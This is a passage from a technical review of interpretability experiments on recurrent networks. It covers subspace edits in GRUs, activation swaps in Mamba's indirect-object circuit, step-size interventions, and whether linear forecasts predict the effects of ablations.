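The subspace edits work almost perfectly in the largest networks and fail completely in the smallest because the update gates close differently. With 1,024 units, the gates close sharply at different positions, so each group of units freezes with a different token in it. With 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together. Each new token goes into the same units as the earlier ones but at a smaller scale, and its magnitude encodes its position. Csordás and colleagues compare this to the layers of an onion.

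The edit in the last column uses this scaling. To replace a token at position $j$, it computes

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where $e$ is a learned vector for each token and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned too. When they fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, accuracy with 64 units fell from 87% to 21%, so the scaling by position does most of the work.

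For a given position and pair of tokens, though, this edit also adds a fixed vector to the state. The assumption that each position has a separate subspace failed in the small networks. The experiment isn't evidence that small GRUs respond nonlinearly to small changes. It also doesn't test $J^k d$, because the real GRU decoded every edited state.

A linearised forecast would probably be more accurate while the large network reads the sequence than while it repeats it. During reading, the gates follow the same pattern for every input, so replacing a token should flip few of them. During repetition, the network receives its own previous output as input. If an edit changes that output from one token to another, the next input jumps, which no Jacobian of the undisturbed run captures. The small networks depend on this feedback to remove each layer before reading the next, and even nonlinear probes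 failed to decode the state without it.

### Interventions in Mamba

Linear edits have also worked in a much larger model. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a Mamba with 370 million parameters on sentences that name three people, say that two of them gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, which the model has to supply. Several experiments suggested that layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso edited the input to the recurrence in that layer.

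For each name and position, they averaged the layer's activations over 50 to 100 sentences. They then subtracted the average for the name in the sentence and added the average for another. After this swap, the model rated the new name above the original more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they didn't transfer well to the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time.

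This is strong evidence that the layer stores names in a roughly linear way. It is weaker evidence that a linear forecast is accurate, because the test checked which of two names scored higher, and a forecast could be off by half and still rank them correctly.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between layers, and then tested connections by replacing them. From the estimates, they selected the smallest set of connections that reached 85% accuracy. It included connections from layer 39 at earlier positions in the sentence, but removing all of those only reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8%. Their gradient estimates were also very low, so the estimates were roughly accurate, but the selection kept connections that had little effect on accuracy.

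*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) comes closest to intervening directly on a gate. It selected heads in Mamba-2 by the activity of their step size. Disturbing the step size did much less damage than silencing the heads' output, which suggests that the step size is not the main route for these heads' influence. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the effect of silencing was larger by 1.70 nats on one kind of target and 7.17 nats on the other (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the differences were 1.40 and 3.82 nats.

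In Mamba-1, the selected channels did respond strongly when the study set the step size itself to zero, which makes a channel hold its state and ignore the current token. In Mamba-2, the study instead zeroed the signal that feeds the step size before the bias is added, so the head kept updating at a constant default rate. "We set the gate to zero" can describe either intervention, even though their linear predictions are very different.

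Slow modes should matter most for early items in a list, and *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) supports this. Interventions on channels identified as long-term memory sharply reduced recall of the first item, including in lists of 16 and 32 items. The effect grew with the number of layers changed. This confirms which channels carry the early items but doesn't test a prediction of how much recall would drop.

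A linear model predicts that the effects of separate interventions add up, so combining interventions is a further test of it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that freezing the selection signals in all six Mamba layers of an image classifier at once reduced accuracy by 1.54 times the sum of the reductions from freezing each layer separately. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, divide the output of another Mamba image classifier into contributions that sum correctly to floating-point precision, but they caution that these contributions do not estimate the effect of an intervention.
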